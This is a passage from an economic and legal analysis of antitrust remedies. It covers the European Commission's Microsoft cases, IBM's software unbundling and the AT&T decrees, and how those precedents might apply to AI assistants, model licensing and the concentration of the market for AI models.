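The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, pursued Microsoft separately from the American authorities. It acted under Article 82 of the EC Treaty (now Article 102), which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. Between 2004 and 2025 it obtained four remedies: disclosure of server protocols, a version of Windows without a media player, a choice screen for browsers, and cheaper office suites without Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings app. All four applied to the same company, so the differences in their results come largely from the remedies themselves.

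### Disclosure of the server protocols

In 1998 Sun Microsystems, which sold servers that competed with Microsoft's, asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its servers work properly in Windows networks. Microsoft refused. According to Samba's *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols*, Sun complained to the European Commission that December. On 24 March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had broken the law by withholding interoperability information from makers of work-group servers since October 1998 and by supplying Windows only together with Windows Media Player. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered a remedy for each offence.

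Work-group servers let the people in an office share files and printers, and they check who may log in. In a large Windows network, several servers share the work of checking log-ins, so they exchange information with each other as well as with PCs. WilmerHale's *Nothing New under the Sun*, a law firm's analysis of the case, explains that the European order covered both kinds of communication. The American decree covered only the traffic between PCs and servers, which was not enough for a rival's server to replace a Windows server in such a network.

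Microsoft had 120 days to produce complete and accurate specifications and had to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The order did not cover source code, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *EU Microsoft Judgment Sparks IP Law Debate* (2007). Rivals would use the specifications to write their own programs that followed the same rules as Microsoft's servers. Microsoft still argued that the Commission's real aim was to let rivals clone its products.

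The Court of First Instance (2007), which heard Microsoft's appeal, rejected that argument and upheld most of the decision. Companies can normally choose whom they deal with, and the owner of a patent or copyright can normally refuse to license it. The court held that a dominant company's refusal becomes an abuse only in exceptional circumstances, which it found where:

- competitors in a neighbouring market cannot do without what the company is withholding;
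- the refusal risks eliminating effective competition in that market;
- the refusal prevents the appearance of a new product that consumers might want; and
- the company has no objective justification for refusing.

The court read two of these conditions broadly. The Commission could act before rivals had disappeared, and a few survivors in niches did not count as effective competition. It was also enough for the Commission to show that the refusal limited technical development, without identifying a particular new product. The refusal did so because customers who preferred other features in a rival's server had to give them up to get one that worked with Windows. Microsoft mainly justified its refusal by saying the protocols were its intellectual property, but the court answered that the exception would never apply if ownership alone could justify a refusal. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission*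 adds that the judges saw no need to decide whether intellectual property rights actually protected the protocols.

Critics feared that the judgment would discourage companies from investing in technology they might have to share. That objection is weaker for protocols than for most inventions, because competitors need a Windows protocol mainly to work with the millions of Windows machines that already use it. They would need it just as much if its design were mediocre.

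Microsoft first asked for royalties of 3.87% of a licensee's product revenue for its patents and 2.98% for the unpatented information. The Commission insisted that the price reflect only what was innovative in the protocols, not the strategic value of being able to connect to Windows, and it judged most of the unpatented technology not innovative. In May 2007 Microsoft cut the rates to 0.7% and 0.5%, but only for sales in Europe. In October, a month after losing in court, it replaced the royalty for the information with a single payment of €10,000 and offered a worldwide patent licence for 0.4%.

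Microsoft also took years to produce usable documentation, as it did in the United States. In January 2006 it offered licensees its source code instead. The Commission had never asked for the code, and rivals would have had to work out the rules from it themselves. That July the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, at €1.5 million for each day of delay. In February 2008 it fined Microsoft another €899 million for the unreasonable royalties, and the court later reduced that fine to €860 million. The penalties for delay and overcharging came to more than twice the original fine.

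The Commission lost on one point in 2007, when the court annulled the article of its decision that ordered Microsoft to pay for an independent trustee with access to the company's staff, documents and source code (van Rooijen, 2007, *Court of First Instance*). The Commission could take outside advice, but it could not delegate its powers of investigation or make Microsoft pay for the trustee.

### Samba's agreement

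Anyone may copy Samba's program, so nobody knows how many copies exist. The project therefore needed a price that did not depend on sales. It also needed permission to publish whatever its programmers wrote.

In December 2007, Samba (2007) announced that the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation, a non-profit that the Software Freedom Law Center had created for the purpose, had signed an agreement with Microsoft. The foundation paid a one-time fee of €10,000 and passed Microsoft's protocol documentation to free-software developers, who had to keep the documents confidential but could publish their code. Samba's *WSPP redline* (2007), the text of the contract, defines distribution to include the right to modify and redistribute source code.

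The contract contained no patent licence, because patent royalties would have brought back the original problem. Instead, Microsoft had to name the patents it believed covered the protocols, so that developers could design around them. Tridgell (2007), who created Samba and led the negotiations, gives a personal account of the terms in *The PFIF Agreement*.

Samba 4.0 appeared in December 2012, almost nine years after the Commission's decision. It could act as a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and log-ins in a Windows network, and its developers credited Microsoft's documentation and the help of Microsoft's engineers. The documentation that Microsoft put online in 2008 may also have helped, but the European case removed the royalty and gave developers the right to publish code.

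### Windows without Media Player

The second remedy in the 2004 decision concerned Microsoft's tying of Windows Media Player to Windows, which had put the player on almost every new PC since 1999. RealNetworks, which made the main competitor, RealPlayer, could not reach as many machines through downloads or deals with PC makers. The Commission feared an indirect network effect, in which music and video companies would encode their files for the player that everyone had and so make the other players less useful. The Court of First Instance agreed that Windows Media Player's guaranteed presence on PCs could shut out rivals even though users could still install another player.

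The order let Microsoft keep selling Windows with Media Player as long as it also offered a version without it. After the Commission rejected the name "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", Microsoft called the second version Windows XP N, for "not with Media Player", and sold it at the same price as the full version.

At a court hearing in April 2006, Microsoft reported that it had sold 1,787 copies of Windows XP N, the version without Windows Media Player, against 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP in the same period. A PC maker that chose XP N would have paid the same price for less, and would then have had to find another player and deal with complaints about programs that relied on the missing parts. It could offer RealPlayer on ordinary Windows by installing it next to Microsoft's player. Record companies and broadcasters saw no change, because Windows Media Player was still on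 practically every PC.

The Commission prohibited Microsoft from rewarding customers for taking its media player but did not require it to charge less for Windows without the player. A discount might have sold more copies of that version, but it would not have solved RealNetworks' problem. The basic versions of competing players were already free, so price was not why RealNetworks was losing customers. It needed content companies to expect that enough people would have its player.

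Windows Media Player did not win the market anyway. From 2005 YouTube played its videos in Adobe's Flash, which ran inside the browser, and many people played music in Apple's iTunes because it came with their iPods. These companies had their own ways to reach Windows users. XP N's failure therefore did less harm than the Commission had reason to fear in 2004, and a better version of the remedy might not have changed much.

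### The browser choice screen

The Norwegian browser company Opera complained in 2007 that Microsoft was tying Internet Explorer to Windows. Microsoft at first planned to sell a European edition of Windows 7 without any browser, much as it had sold Windows XP N without Media Player. It settled instead, and in December 2009 the Commission made Microsoft's commitments binding for five years.

From March 2010, European users whose default browser was Internet Explorer saw a screen offering 12 browsers. The five most popular appeared first, in an order that was meant to be random, and users could scroll sideways to see the other seven. The screen arrived as a Windows update, so it also reached people who already owned a PC. PC makers could install other browsers and make them the default. Soon after the launch, outside programmers noticed that some browsers were more likely to appear in certain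 positions because Microsoft had used a faulty shuffling method. Microsoft corrected it within days.

The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the choice screen by November 2010, but that figure does not show how many people would have changed browser anyway. According to StatCounter, which measures web traffic, Chrome's share in Europe rose from 5.1% in December 2009 to 14.6% a year later, and Firefox overtook Internet Explorer, 38.1% to 37.5%. In North America, which had no choice screen, Chrome reached 12.8% in the same month. Google was promoting Chrome heavily everywhere, so most of its rise in Europe probably had little to do with the screen.

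Microsoft accidentally created a better test when it left the browser choice screen out of a 2011 update for Windows 7. About 15 million users did not see the screen between May 2011 and July 2012. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that its daily downloads fell by 63% to about 20,000 in that time, then rose to about 50,000 when the screen returned. It estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads. Mozilla had an interest in reporting a large loss, and some of these people would not have kept using Firefox, but such a sharp recovery is hard to explain without the screen.

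The Commission relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. The company's December 2011 report found no problem, though an outside tester could have discovered the missing browser choice screen on the first day by checking one new PC. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for breaking binding commitments of this kind.

A choice screen suits browsers because the applications barrier is low for them. Nearly every website works in all the main browsers, so people who switch lose almost nothing and tend to stay with their choice. In the first section's worked example, where apps favoured the larger platform, users who switched to the smaller one through a choice screen drifted back.

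### The Teams commitments

Slack, a workplace messaging service, complained to the Commission in 2020 that Microsoft had tied Teams to its office suites. According to *No more Teams huddle*, an account of the case by the law firm Hausfeld, the Commission suspected Microsoft of abusing its dominance in online versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, and its concerns covered the period from April 2019.

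Microsoft tried to settle the matter on its own. In October 2023 it began selling suites without Teams in Europe, at €2 less per user per month for large customers, and in 2024 it did the same elsewhere. The Commission thought this insufficient and issued formal charges in June 2024. In 2025 it asked competitors and customers about a fuller offer from Microsoft, and that September it made an improved version binding.

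The most important change was to price. After the consultation, Microsoft increased the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Microsoft must also show the version without Teams wherever it advertises a suite that includes it. Both measures address weaknesses of XP N, which cost the same as the full product and which few buyers would have come across.

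The price gap between suites with and without Teams determines how much better a rival must be. Suppose Slack costs €7 a month and a suite without Teams is €2 cheaper. A customer who replaces Teams with Slack pays €5 more a month, so Slack has to be worth €5 a month more to that customer than Teams. With a gap of €3, it has to be worth €4 more. In general, the extra value a rival must offer equals its price minus the gap.

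The commitments also give competing services access to certain Microsoft products and let them embed the web versions of Office programs in their own products and integrate their services into Microsoft's. In *Evolving our productivity offerings*, Microsoft promised interfaces whose access to customer data in its email, file-storage and identity systems is "effectively equivalent" to what Teams gets. Customers in Europe can export their Teams messages to another service. The commitments last seven years, except those on interoperability and data portability, which last ten, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

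Verdict reports that customers worldwide could choose suites with or without Teams from 1 November 2025. Microsoft extended the offer beyond Europe voluntarily, so regulators elsewhere cannot enforce it. In May 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a broader investigation of Microsoft's business software. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) raised concerns about bundling and technical ties even though British customers could already buy suites without Teams. The CMA also said it would study how well the commitments were working. The most useful evidence of the offer's effect would be the share of new customers who choose a suite without Teams, and how many of them then pay for a competing service.

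### Why disclosure was more useful than unbundling

| Remedy | Who had to act before a rival could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Server protocols | The rival's own programmers | Samba could replace a Windows domain controller by 2012 |
| Windows without Media Player | PC makers, who paid full price for a reduced product | 1,787 copies sold by April 2006 |
| Browser choice screen | Each user, once | 84 million downloads in the first months |
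| Suites without Teams | The customer's purchasing department | A wider price gap since November 2025 |

Disclosure helped because Samba already had a working product, users who wanted it and programmers who had spent years working out the protocols by hand. The documentation replaced that work. No PC maker or office manager had to buy anything unfamiliar first, but XP N depended on companies that gained nothing from choosing it. Once the Samba developers had published their code, Microsoft could not withdraw it.

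No one had built a competing server from similar documentation under the American decree, but the European terms suited an organisation that was already competing. But disclosure was the hardest remedy to enforce, and it took two further fines and three and a half years to produce usable terms. Checking a protocol specification required engineers, whereas anyone with a PC could check whether the choice screen appeared.

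### AI assistants in office suites

Microsoft and Google both sell AI assistants for their office suites in ways that resemble the Teams bundle. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, which Google includes in Workspace, draft documents and answer questions about a company's files and emails.

Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot for businesses in November 2023 as an add-on at $30 per user per month. By January 2026 it had 15 million paying users, about 3% of the more than 450 million business users of Microsoft's suites. But many customers also receive a simpler version, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge. A competitor of Microsoft pointed the CMA to the list of licences that include Copilot Chat (Anonymous provider of AI services, 2026).

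Google went further in January 2025, when it added Gemini to its Workspace Standard plan and raised the price from $12 to $14 per user per month. Gemini had been a $20 add-on. By the earlier calculation, a rival assistant that also cost $20 had only to be slightly better than Gemini when Google sold Gemini separately. Once every plan included Gemini, the rival had to be worth $20 more, because businesses paid for it on top of the plan. If a regulator made Google also offer the old plan at $12, the rival would still have to be worth $18 more.

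Unbundling would therefore do little at Google's price gap, and a larger gap would cost customers money. Restoring the rival's original position would take a gap of $20, which could mean charging $32 again for what now costs $14. A more reasonable minimum gap is what it costs the supplier to run the assistant. Unlike a media player, which costs nothing to copy onto another PC, an assistant uses computing power each time someone asks it a question, so a supplier saves money on customers who do without it and can afford to charge them less.

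In consumer plans, the problem has been that customers did not know about the cheaper option. In January 2025 (Corbeels, 2026, *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*), Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions and raised their prices, by $3 a month in the United States. Subscribers could keep the old features at the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan. Australia's competition regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that subscribers learned of Classic only if they began to cancel, and Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. In July 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft had misled British customers by obscuring the cheaper plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Italy's competition authority also opened a consumer-law case about the price rise, PlayGround.ru reported.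 These cases may produce refunds and clearer notices, but they are not aimed at making room for competing assistants.

The CMA's separate investigation of Microsoft's business software could do that. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal category for companies with "substantial and entrenched market power". The proposal covers productivity suites, operating systems for PCs and servers, databases and security software (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA can impose conduct requirements on a designated company to prevent future harm without proving past harm. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027.

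The CMA has not decided what it would require. According to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, it is investigating whether other AI providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot and whether bundled features put customers off buying alternatives. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal, saying that its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable and that customers can use competing services alongside them. *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, also opposes designation.

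Microsoft's claim of openness has some support. Anthropic's assistant Claude, for example, has been able to connect to Microsoft 365 since October 2025, and Microsoft uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot. Model makers can therefore still earn revenue from a bundle that keeps competing assistants out of offices. Any harm falls on those assistants and on the customers who might have preferred them.

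However, competitors that have access today may not have the same access as Microsoft. To answer a question about a contract, an assistant has to search the company's email, files and meeting notes while respecting each employee's permissions, and to be useful it has to work inside the document the employee has open. The CMA is asking whether Microsoft's own services get deeper access to this data and these interfaces than competitors do. It also suggests that features which learn from use become more valuable the longer people use them. If so, an employee who has used Copilot for two years would find a rival assistant worse at first, even if the rival's model were better.

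The Teams commitments offer a starting point, but they measure equal access against what Teams receives. A rule for assistants would have to use Copilot as the benchmark, including new features as Microsoft adds them. It would also need a way to export employees' instructions, saved prompts and automated tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell assistants to businesses, so, like Samba, they could use the access immediately. An outside assistant that can read a whole company's email is a security risk, so Microsoft would have good reasons to set conditions, but also an incentive to set too many. Testing compliance would be easier than it was for the server protocols, since engineers could give Copilot and a rival the same task on the same files and compare which data each could reach.

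Unbundling would work better for Copilot than it did for Media Player if a regulator required Microsoft to charge significantly less for the version without Copilot and to show customers that version. It would mainly help customers who want to replace the assistant, but it would not make the replacement work well. For the paid version of Copilot, which businesses already buy separately, interfaces and defaults matter more than bundling.

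The case for restricting Google is weaker. The CMA's designations of Google cover search and mobile platforms but not Workspace, the challenger to Microsoft in office suites. Including Gemini in Workspace for $2 may be one of the few ways to persuade a business to leave Word and Excel, so a bundling ban on both companies could protect rival assistants but make Microsoft's suite harder to challenge.

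## Unbundling, compulsory licensing and separation at IBM and AT&T

The histories of IBM and AT&T provide evidence on separation and patent licensing that the Microsoft cases do not. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order to split Microsoft before it took effect. American authorities broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, almost three decades after a settlement opened its patents to other companies. IBM, the dominant computer maker before the PC, began charging separately for software when it faced an antitrust suit.

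### IBM's free software

IBM's main business in the 1960s was mainframes, large computers that cost companies and government agencies from $100,000 to several million dollars. The Justice Department estimated that IBM took about 70% of the revenue from general-purpose computers. IBM charged one price for the machine, the programs and the help of its engineers.

IBM had already settled one antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to sell machines that it had previously only leased and to license its patents. It also had to run its Service Bureau Corporation separately, as an interviewee told the Computer History Museum (2013). These terms helped dealers in used machines and companies that wanted to make similar hardware. They did little for software makers, whose problem was that IBM gave programs away. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, free programs from computer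 makers undercut the independent companies trying to sell software by the mid-1960s.

### The decision to price software separately

Control Data, a computer maker, sued IBM in 1968, and IBM expected the Justice Department to do the same. IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, thought the company would lose if it had to defend tying software to hardware. That December its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., announced a task force to study the issue. The Justice Department sued anyway in January 1969. On 23 June IBM offered 17 programs for separate lease.

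Evidence from inside IBM strongly suggests that antitrust pressure led it to unbundle. Hugh Williams and Burton Grad, who served on the task force, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that IBM acted mainly to avoid a government suit, and Williams thought it would otherwise have waited another five years. Economists who had testified for IBM argued in 1983 that it mainly wanted to cut the cost of supporting customers. The law professor Tim Wu replies in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2023) that Watson's autobiography settles the matter.

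It is harder to say whether software would have become a separate product without antitrust pressure. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that it probably would have, because computer companies have bundled and unbundled products throughout their history. Williams's five-year estimate fits that view, since it implies that the threat of a lawsuit affected when IBM unbundled software more than whether it did. Wu also thinks the suit sped up the change, and that it kept IBM from bundling software again while the case continued.

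When IBM began charging for software, it cut its hardware prices by only 3%, which caused an outcry. Customers who bought programs elsewhere saved little on the machine, just as PC makers saved nothing by choosing Windows XP N. But independent companies no longer had to compete with free programs. Williams recalled that IBM's lawyers also required a profit on each program, so IBM could not undercut the independents indefinitely. Some companies took programs IBM had distributed for free, added features and sold the result. Grad said several major products began this way.

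The new market did not include operating systems. IBM kept these free, along with one programming language for maintaining them, on the grounds that a computer could not run without them. Makers of database software such as Cincom and Software AG competed successfully with IBM. No company had much success against CICS, IBM's program for processing transactions from many terminals, although IBM charged for it from the start. Even after IBM began charging for operating systems, no major company challenged it in that market.

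Williams attributed part of this pattern to how IBM sold computers. Its first proposal to a new customer usually included an operating system, a language and CICS, and independent companies got a chance to sell their products later, when the customer wanted to add something. Separate pricing therefore helped companies whose programs worked alongside IBM's, but it did little for anyone who wanted to replace IBM's platform.

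### Thirteen years in court

The Justice Department's case against IBM lasted until January 1982. The trial alone took six years, and IBM called 856 witnesses. The government wanted separate prices for hardware, software and support, and it reserved the right to ask for a break-up. It also asked the court to stop IBM from introducing hardware that would probably earn much less than its other products, because the government suspected IBM of selling some models cheaply to drive out rivals.

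Critics saw that request as protection from competition. Reason's *IBM* (1974) pointed out that IBM's competitor Telex had complained in its own suit that IBM cut prices to match Telex's. Crandall and Jackson's *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* (2011) argues that the rule might even have kept IBM out of new products such as personal computers.

The Reagan administration dropped the IBM case as "without merit", so the court never ordered a remedy. Wu argues that the case changed IBM anyway. Lawyers decided what managers could say in meetings, and managers avoided discussing market share. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, it used parts from other companies and licensed the operating system from Microsoft without asking for exclusivity, so Microsoft could supply the same system to Compaq and other makers of compatible PCs.

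The PC team used outside parts mainly to save time. But an exclusive licence would have been just as quick, so Wu suspects that fear of another antitrust case played a part. He concedes that the evidence for this is weaker than for the software decision. He also quotes an article in which Grad credits the 1969 decision with setting the model for PC software, but Grad had earlier, in 1985, called any influence on the PC "pretty remotely indirect".

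Crandall and Jackson attribute IBM's decline to cheaper chips and its own choices. They note that its share price rose 60% between January 1969 and January 1981, against 17% for the S&P 500, and fell behind only after the case ended. This is good evidence that the lawsuit did not cripple IBM, but it doesn't refute Wu, because the licence with Microsoft could hurt IBM only once compatible PCs had spread. Whatever IBM's reasons for agreeing to it, the licence kept PC hardware competitive while the operating system market tipped to Microsoft.

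The European Commission suspended its own case against IBM in August 1984, after IBM formally committed to giving competitors interface information for its System/370 mainframes within about four months of announcing a product. Companies such as Amdahl and Fujitsu, whose computers ran IBM's software, could then adapt sooner when IBM changed its designs. Like the server order against Microsoft twenty years later, the commitment covered an interface that the dominant company kept changing. IBM also agreed to sell these mainframes in Europe with little or no memory, so that customers could buy memory elsewhere. The commitment lasted until 1995, but Crandall and Jackson think that makers of compatible mainframes never affected the market as much as Apple did.

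### The 1956 decree and Bell Labs' patents

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most of America's telephone network. The local Bell companies bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research by another subsidiary, Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a split, and the settlement of January 1956 left AT&T intact.

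The settlement's two main terms required AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties and its later ones for reasonable fees, and barred it from every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. About 58% of them were most useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs did basic research and had worked on radar and other military technology during the war.

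Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used this mixture to measure the effects of compulsory licensing. They counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, because an inventor who builds on a patent must cite it even if the licence is free. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners, each with the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations as a Bell patent.

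The two groups received nearly the same number of citations until 1954. Bell's patents received more from 1955, after AT&T had proposed the licensing terms, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Between 1955 and 1960, every 100 Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the roughly 11.5 they would have received without the decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced roughly 940 extra citations.

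Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations to Bell's patents. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to exchange patents with its licensees, which was difficult for newcomers with no patents to exchange. Four large companies that already had such agreements with Bell, including General Electric and RCA, did not cite its patents any more often after 1955, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technology is unlikely to explain the increase.

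Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The researchers estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion, which is an upper limit because they assumed that nobody would have made the inventions without the decree.

Almost none of the extra citations came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A company could now make a telephone using Bell's patents, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. Outside telecommunications, AT&T did not control the customers, and the ban on entering other businesses kept it from competing with its licensees. The published version of the study, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), reached the same conclusion. Watzinger and colleagues also did a broader count of patents in the fields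 where Bell held any, and found a small increase in telecommunications and a much larger one elsewhere.

AT&T kept inventing after it was ordered to share its inventions. Its citations of its own patents fell slightly, and it shifted research towards telecommunications, but its research spending kept pace with its revenue. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return, so it had little reason to cut research. A company without that guarantee might cut research under a similar order, especially if the order also covered future inventions.

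### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, alleging that its local companies had obstructed long-distance competitors, refused to connect other makers' equipment and steered their own purchases to Western Electric. According to the Federal Judicial Center, AT&T argued that it needed to remain a single company because its profits from long-distance and business calls kept local service cheap. William Baxter, who took over the case in 1981, wanted to separate the regulated local monopolies from the businesses that could face competition.

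AT&T settled on 8 January 1982, the day the Justice Department dropped the IBM case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required AT&T to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies in January 1984. They had to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. The judgment also barred them from providing long-distance service or making equipment, and AT&T from buying them back. AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and could now enter the computer business. Baxter's deputy expected AT&T to become the competitor IBM lacked, but it never became a major computer maker.

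Independent equipment makers gained quickly after the break-up. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American telephone equipment makers rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell was not active. After the break-up, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but it produced as many highly cited or otherwise important patents as before. Free patents had changed little in telephone equipment, but the break-up gave independent companies customers who were free to buy from them.

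The benefits for long-distance callers are harder to assess. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90% in 1984 to 65% in 1990 and 48% in 1996. Crandall and Jackson credit the equal-access rule and argue that the government could have imposed it without breaking up the company. Canada did so in the 1990s, and its prices fell faster than American prices. They concede that Canada could learn from the American experience. U.S. regulators had also tried for decades before the breakup to open AT&T's markets without separating the company. Much of the fall in long-distance prices came from regulators moving costs onto customers' monthly bills, so competition does not explain all of it.

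The Canadian comparison provides little evidence about equipment, where the problem was that the Bell companies preferred to buy from their own manufacturer. The break-up removed their incentive to do so. AT&T later found that other network operators were reluctant to buy equipment from a competitor, and in 1996 it voluntarily separated its manufacturing business as Lucent.

Local service remained close to a monopoly while the decree was in force, because each regional company still owned the only telephone line to most homes. Competition came mainly from mobile phones and cable television networks. Crandall and Jackson think the biggest influence on today's market was a 1970 rule that kept telephone companies out of cable television, because it meant that other companies owned a second wire into many homes.

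A 1996 law replaced the decree, and the companies then began to recombine. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, absorbed several of the others, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon, formed from two more regional companies and the independent GTE, bought MCI, AT&T's main long-distance rival. This did not restore the old monopoly, because customers could by then choose mobile or cable service. A separation therefore need not be permanent if it lasts until there are other ways to reach customers, though few people in 1982 could have predicted what those would be.

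### What the remedies needed

The AT&T decree had a clear technical boundary. A local company carried a call within its own area and handed it to a long-distance carrier at a known point. The decree required competitors' calls and AT&T's to be equally likely to fail, which engineers could check. IBM drew its own line between programs it sold and operating systems it gave away. Grad said that no theoretical argument supported the line and that the task force expected a lawsuit to move it within five years. Nobody sued, so the line stayed where IBM had drawn it for much longer.

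Patents and software cost almost nothing to copy, and a licence doesn't stop the owner from using them. Once AT&T had to license its patents free to any applicant, there was little left to negotiate. A telephone network is too expensive to duplicate, so competitors needed continuing access to it, and someone had to set the terms. Federal regulators set the charges for connecting long-distance calls and cut them from about 36 cents a minute at each end to about half a cent by 2010, adjusted for inflation. The court also kept overseeing the decree, and the companies spent years arguing about which businesses the regional companies could enter.

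### Separation and licensing in AI

Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, want regulators to use telecommunications as a precedent for AI. They estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. By 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon had invested $6 billion in Anthropic. They want regulators to cancel exclusive partnerships that restrict competition, to require dominant suppliers of computing power to treat all customers alike, and to separate the businesses where these measures are not enough.

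In November 2024 the Justice Department sought a separation of this kind in its search case against Google, proposing that Google be made to sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments, because it worried about unintended effects on a changing industry.

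Anthropic's objection is serious because labs pay for training long before they earn money from a model, whereas the regional telephone companies began with paying customers and regulated prices. Anthropic also buys computing from both Google and Amazon, so neither controls its supply the way Western Electric controlled that of the Bell companies. A ban on exclusive terms might achieve much of what a forced sale would, with less harm to the lab. If a regulator did want separation, the boundary would be easy to find because a lab and its investor are already different companies that deal by contract. Splitting Google's cloud business from Gemini would be much harder, since Google designs the chips, runs the data centres and trains the model itself.

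For licensing, the closest equivalent to Bell's patents is probably a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. AI companies' patents would reveal little because the companies keep their most valuable training methods secret. Weights are easy to copy and would give a competitor a working model, but newer models would soon overtake it, and nobody could recall the weights if someone removed the safeguards. Some companies already publish weights voluntarily, so an order would matter mainly for the strongest models, where the benefit to competitors and the risk of misuse are greatest. Training data is also easy to copy, but much of it belongs to publishers or contains private information. Computing capacity is more like the telephone network, since capacity that one company uses is unavailable to another, and a regulator would have to set prices and decide who goes first. Even free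 weights would do little for a rival assistant if a competitor controlled the phone or office software through which it would reach customers. Bell's patents similarly did little for telephone makers that could not sell to the Bell companies.

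## Whether developers lock in a leading AI model

If the cycle between users and developers that protected Windows also worked for AI models, developers who build on the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gather around one supplier and find a second too expensive to support. Their choice would make that one supplier more valuable to everyone else.

One developer's choice of model probably does little for anyone else. A person who uses a legal research app gains nothing when thousands of other apps run on the same model, and often doesn't know which model it is. In the first section's worked example, users who moved to the smaller platform gave up the larger one's exclusive apps. When an app's developer changes models, the users keep the app and give up nothing, so N is close to zero. Switching costs could still tie individual developers to a supplier, and the market could still become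 concentrated if only a few companies can afford to train a good model.

### Market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest suppliers fell from about 95% to 81%.

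These shares are rough because Du had data on prices and training costs but not on sales, and estimated the shares from unspecified proxies. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" using the 2,500 cut-off from the 2010 US merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered the cut-off to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The cut-offs help authorities decide which mergers to examine, but do not show whether a market has tipped.

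The best-known alternative figures come from venture capital firms that have invested in the companies they rank. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32% of business use in its *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*. It surveyed 150 technical leaders at AI start-ups and large companies, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). In contrast, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending. The firm is an investor in OpenAI and polled 100 executives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

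| Source | What it measures | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, early 2026 | Unexplained proxies | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13% | 2,086 |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Business use of model APIs | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 2,130 to 2,300 |
| a16z, forecast for 2026 | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,460 to 3,580 |

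The HHI ranges for the two surveys are calculated from their published shares and allow for the companies they leave out. Each survey ranks the investor's own company first, though the surveys' different samples may explain part of the gap between their results.

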